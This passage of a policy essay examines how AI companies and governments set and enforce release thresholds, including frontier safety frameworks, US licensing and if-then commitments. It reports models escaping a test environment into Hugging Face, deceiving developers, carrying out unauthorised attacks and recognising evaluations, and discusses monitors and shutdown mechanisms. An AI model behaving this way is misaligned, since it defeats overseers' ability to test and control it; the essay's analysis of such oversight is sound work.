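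Analysts can allow for faster progress by using wide ranges, but these do not help if AI gains a kind of ability that the model leaves out. They could also watch for signposts that the model needs revising. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if, for example, AI automates more than half of AI research. They advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and people still argue about their importance after AI crosses them.

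### Exploring assumptions instead of forecasting

Supporters of exploratory models reply that these models don't have to predict the future, only show what would follow from different assumptions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that governments underuse simulation in AI policy, and that simulation is valuable because it reveals unintended consequences and how people adapt to a rule. *WhatIf* (2026) similarly treats simulations of large populations as a way for policymakers to reason together rather than to make predictions.

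This is a good reply when the aim is to find out how a policy could fail. Readers can learn from Gan's model that a safety requirement might lead companies to race harder, even if they don't accept a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. They only have to find the mechanism plausible, and can then look for evidence of it.

The reply is less convincing for robustness scores. Whether an option succeeds in 80 percent of futures depends on the ranges the analyst chose and on how the model connects causes to effects. Testing the same options in several models with different structures would help more than adding futures, especially if the analyst reports where the models disagree.

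Narrower questions would also be easier to model. In the running example, the choice between Stage and Shared depended partly on whether giving public bodies access would help defenders more than it increased the risk of leaks. Analysts could study that using records of past break-ins and data on how quickly hospitals patch their software, without forecasting when AGI will arrive.

### Language models as modelers

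Language models can reduce the work of building these models and rebuilding them when they go out of date. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn plain descriptions of a problem into working simulations. ChatGPT identified the main components, suggested other perspectives on the problem, combined everything into one specification and wrote the program. The researchers checked and corrected its work along the way. The resulting program runs in the EMA Workbench, a common software package for RDM and MORDM.

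Researchers used a language model to build models of the lake problem and of a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market, and the results were acceptable after a few rounds of correction. The lake problem is a weak test because its code is public and may have been in the language model's training data. The electricity problem was a better test, since earlier studies had modelled it in different ways. Both cases were hypothetical, so they do not show whether parties to a real dispute would accept a model built this way. A language model may suggest perspectives that researchers overlooked, but Stern's advice to start by asking stakeholders about their concerns still applies.

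Researchers can also use language models to play the actors in a simulation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has them run competing AI companies in a race that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a company can make a safe move and advance by 1 step, or an unsafe one and advance by 1.5. Unsafe moves add to the risk of losing everything at the end. The language models played more extreme strategies than people did, so a simulation that used them in place of executives or officials could give a misleading picture of how a real race would go.

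Some research on AI futures already depends on AI. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. Three language models did most of the drafting for Sarma and colleagues, while human researchers directed and fact-checked the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make these systems and also compete in the race that such research describes. Before relying on a model built with these systems, parties who distrust the companies would have good reason to ask independent researchers to reproduce it.

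## Would AI companies and governments be bound by the result?

The company in the running example could pay for an excellent analysis, read it, and still release its model as planned. MORDM, threshold tables and deliberative polls don't oblige a model's owner to follow the result. Whether these methods could guide real decisions therefore depends on who decides now and what could stop them.

### What companies have promised

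The leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous abilities and state what they will do if a model acquires them. The UK Government recommended this approach in 2023, asking companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds and recommends safeguards.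 Company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI consults outside experts and the US government "where appropriate", but they have no vote.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar triggers, which they call AI Safety Levels and Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that all three companies name the bodies that decide and promise to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and some form of outside oversight among the features these policies share.

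Of the four positions on opposed goals, these frameworks most resemble the one that sets thresholds. But the company sets every threshold, and the thresholds mainly address the caution party's fears. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. To qualify for a threshold, a harm must also be measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual concentration of power would probably not qualify, so the dispersal party has no threshold. The growth party has none either, since the framework does not define what delay would be too long. But the growth party needs one less, because the leaders who make the final decision run a business that earns money from releases.

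### A threshold crossed and a release stopped

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and announced that it would rewrite its safety framework.

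On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it by the end of the month, with stronger safeguards. The framework allowed this because it required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were adequate, even though it wanted to release the model.

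The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not get that far. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the company had cancelled the launch because of the model's deception and overreach. This is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release. The decision also had downsides for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that it came just before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

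However, the 2025 framework has no threshold for deception. It lists a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards, including by deception, only as a subject for further research, so nobody could have used it to predict which test result would cancel a launch. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the version already on the market. In simulations, that version carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and invented identities to deceive software developers. The public therefore knows that OpenAI accepted one model and rejected the next, but not what threshold it used.

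On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review this document, and any one of them could veto the run. This would make it easier to stop a dangerous run, but only company employees would have a veto, not the people whom a run or a delay might harm.

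### Thresholds that depend on rivals

A company that sets its own thresholds can also move them. OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework just as a model approached the highest threshold, which could look like an attempt to avoid that threshold. Yet at least one change that August made the rules stricter. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. According to Constantin, OpenAI had left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do.

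Some safety rules depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Mengesha notes that Anthropic also allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another company passes a threshold without them, and describes this as a relaxation of commitments.

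A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if attackers can already use a rival's model, withholding a similar one protects few people and deprives everyone else of its benefits. But the clauses also let the least careful company determine how far the others may relax their safeguards. If one developer cuts its safeguards from 80 to 50 on some scale, the others could go down to 51, and if it cuts them further, the others could follow.

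A promise to tighten safeguards if rivals do the same would have the opposite effect. It would suit situations like the two-country race described earlier, in which, for some payoffs, each side wants to match the other. OpenAI took a step in this direction in late 2026, when it proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). To help establish a common scale, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text.

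The proposal leaves the exact threshold open, which could be a serious weakness. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay to prevent a climate disaster. When they did not know where the threshold was, their contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies would have the same difficulty, and would also have a commercial reason to assume the threshold is far away.

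### What governments can require

Jackson argues that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should make such decisions. Even if OpenAI behaves responsibly, its rivals may use any delay to get ahead. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

The US government has already restricted the release of AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the launch of Sol at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the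 result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

The government therefore has something close to a veto, and the public cannot tell which objectives guide its decisions. Officials could block a model because it threatens hospitals, because they want to help a favored company, or because they dislike its developer, and outsiders would see the same decision in each case. The dispersal party may gain nothing from moving the decision from a company to a secretive government.

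Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would give these powers a clearer legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. They differ in other ways:

- The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
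- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

When nobody can agree, a requirement for approval suits the caution party, because the company must hold the model until officials act, while a regulator that can only block releases suits the growth party, because the company goes ahead unless officials act. The timing of a law matters too. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

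The European Union relies more on standards that companies write under supervision. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, leaves each company to define the level of risk it considers acceptable. This resembles the threshold position, with a regulator who can object to the thresholds.

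OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and a California law on AI transparency. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, this framework covers any foreseeable scenario in which one incident causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. The corresponding figures in the company's voluntary framework are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because they have different purposes. The definition of harm can therefore matter as much as the threshold for the model's abilities. For example, an attack on a hospital network that killed 200 people would count as severe under the May framework but not under the voluntary one.

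International agreements currently require less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

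None of these arrangements seems to require anyone to publish the trade-offs, such as what each affected group would have gained under the rejected options. Public consultation happens mostly in separate forums, many of which AI companies sponsor.

### Agreeing now on what to do later

An adaptive plan sets out a first step and the signposts that would prompt a change. Its counterpart in AI policy is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to take a certain step if a model shows a certain ability. The safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments.

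These plans can help parties who disagree about the future. Suppose the company in the running example releases its model to everyone, but promises to switch to Shared if tests show that the safeguards are failing. If the safeguards fail and the warning arrives in time, the growth party's score rises from 30 to 48, the caution party's from 0 to 45 and the dispersal party's from 20 to 40. Scores in the other two futures stay the same. All three parties therefore prefer this plan to an unconditional Release if they think there is any chance of failure, even if they disagree about how likely it is.

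The plan beats Shared by two votes to one, because the growth and dispersal parties prefer it. But the caution and dispersal parties still prefer Hold to the plan on average, and Shared beats Hold, so the company again faces a cycle and the dispute remains unresolved.

Real signposts also make mistakes, and then forecasts matter again. Let *p* be the probability that the growth party gives to failing safeguards, *d* the share of failures that the tests detect in time, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when the safeguards are working. A false alarm costs the growth party 22 points by replacing Release with Shared. The party gains from the signpost only if:

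18 × *p* × *d* > 22 × (1 − *p*) × *f*

If *p* is 10 percent and *d* is 90 percent, *f* must be below about 8 percent. The caution party would welcome false alarms because it scores Shared above Release in every future. Two parties who have agreed to use a signpost may therefore disagree about how sensitive it should be.

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models about every four weeks for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, about three new generations would arrive before anyone could confirm that the company had crossed the threshold. The framework also includes a leading indicator, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, but this may be harder to define.

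Even an early signpost can come too late if AI progresses faster than expected. Suppose a company needs four months to notice a warning and build safeguards, and it expects a dangerous ability to double every seven months. It should act when the ability reaches about 67 percent of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 3.6 months instead, it will reach the dangerous level about two months later, when the safeguards are only half finished. To get the full four months, the company would have had to act at about 46 percent.

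A late warning is worse if the company cannot undo its decision. For example, a company cannot recall a model that anyone can download, although it can restrict one that runs on its own servers.

Automatic responses can save time when the warning is clear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. The company can also halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Sarma and colleagues advised against automatic "trip wires" because people argue about what a threshold means, but whether a model has reached the internet is less open to dispute, and a mistaken stop does little harm. An automatic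 ban on a model's release would be much harder to justify to the growth party.

A company that tests its own models has a stake in the result and can influence it without falsifying anything. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the company runs five independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 67 percent. Outsiders can guard against this only if they know how many tests the company ran.

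They may also struggle to find out who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Who does the testing inside the company would matter less if there were also an outside tester, but that tester would need enough access to the model to find what the company might have missed.

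Independent testers also face the problem that a model may behave differently when tested. The UK institute noted that Astra often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding tests that overcome this or assuming the model's abilities match a cautious upper estimate. The second approach protects against hidden abilities but produces more false alarms, which revives the dispute between the growth and caution parties.

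### Analysis that justifies a choice already made

A decision maker with its own interests may use an analysis to defend what it has already decided, and the choice of method makes this easy. With the three original options in the running example, adding the scores, taking their median and rescaling them each produced a different winner, and people have defended all three rules on respectable grounds. A company could try all three in private and publish the result that favors its plan without saying anything false.

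Mengesha gives reasons to expect companies to resist tighter rules. Companies profit from speed, while the benefits of caution go mostly to others. Fixed triggers expose trade-offs and limit what managers can do later, and vagueness helps a company bargain with regulators and competitors.

Supporters of open analysis can reply that published objectives and thresholds make such behavior visible. If the company announces its rule before it sees the scores, it cannot quietly switch to another. Outsiders can also work out which weights would justify the company's choice, such as Stage over Shared. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this reply some support. Because the company's rules were public, outsiders could compare the release of Astra with them, whereas critics of the US government have no published criteria to compare its decisions with.

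But visibility restrains a decision maker only if somebody can respond. Customers and investors can pressure a company, but they may push it toward less caution. Jackson reports that some of OpenAI's users threatened to leave because it had withheld a model, and that investors seemed to react badly to talk of safety concerns. Publication also does little for people whose goals are missing from the document. Anyone can read OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons, but the dispersal party would still need a way to add a threshold of its own.

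Companies also try to influence the laws that would bind them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) supports government testing before release, independent assessments, and measures to slow frontier development when safety falls behind. It also asks governments to help cyber defenders get advanced AI, which could bring AI companies more customers. These may all be good policies, but the list reflects one party's choice of objectives, so a legislature that starts from it should ask the other parties what they would add.

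Mengesha's own proposal would back published plans with penalties. A public authority would keep a registry of possible AI crises, drawn up by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their plan were met. Good plans could earn lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

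The registry is meant for crises, but the same arrangement could apply to releases. Its main weakness is that organisations write their own triggers, so a company could avoid losing its bond by choosing triggers that will almost never occur. The panel would need the power to reject such plans, and some of its members would have to come from groups the companies did not choose.

### What a trial would need

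A company or government could test these methods on a single decision at modest cost. At a minimum, a useful trial would involve these steps:

1. Choose a decision that is still open and narrow enough to model, such as which organisations get early access to one new model.
2. Let parties that the decision maker did not select add objectives and options, and record whether each party counts more or less of each quantity as better.
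3. Publish the objectives, the thresholds and the method of choosing before anyone sees the results.
4. Have independent analysts test the options in at least two models with different structures, then publish the Pareto set and the results at every threshold.
5. Require the decision maker to explain its choice, including whose thresholds the choice misses and which rejected options would have met them.
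6. Agree on signposts, and name who will measure them, who must respond and how quickly.

Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, such as companies' working exploits and any government intelligence about likely attackers. Reviewers with security clearance could check this material on behalf of the other parties. The objectives and thresholds rarely need the same protection, because an attacker would learn very little from a rule such as "no release if the model can break into a major browser unaided."

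The trial should also test whether the analysis affects the decision. Before the work begins, the decision maker could give an independent body a sealed statement of what it would do without the analysis. If the final choice matched the statement in a single case, that would prove little, because the original plan may have been right. If they matched in all ten of ten cases, including some where the analysis favored another option, the analysis probably served only to justify the original plans. A company could cheat by submitting a false statement and then appearing to change its mind, so the independent body should compare the statement with the company's earlier launch plans and budgets.

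None of these steps would force the decision maker to accept an unwelcome result. A company could partly bind itself by contracting with an outside body to delay a release by, say, 60 days if the model missed a published threshold. The growth party would know the maximum delay under the contract, and the caution party would have time to examine the failure. A government could make the same rule a condition of its pre-release reviews, but it would first have to publish the criteria it now keeps secret.
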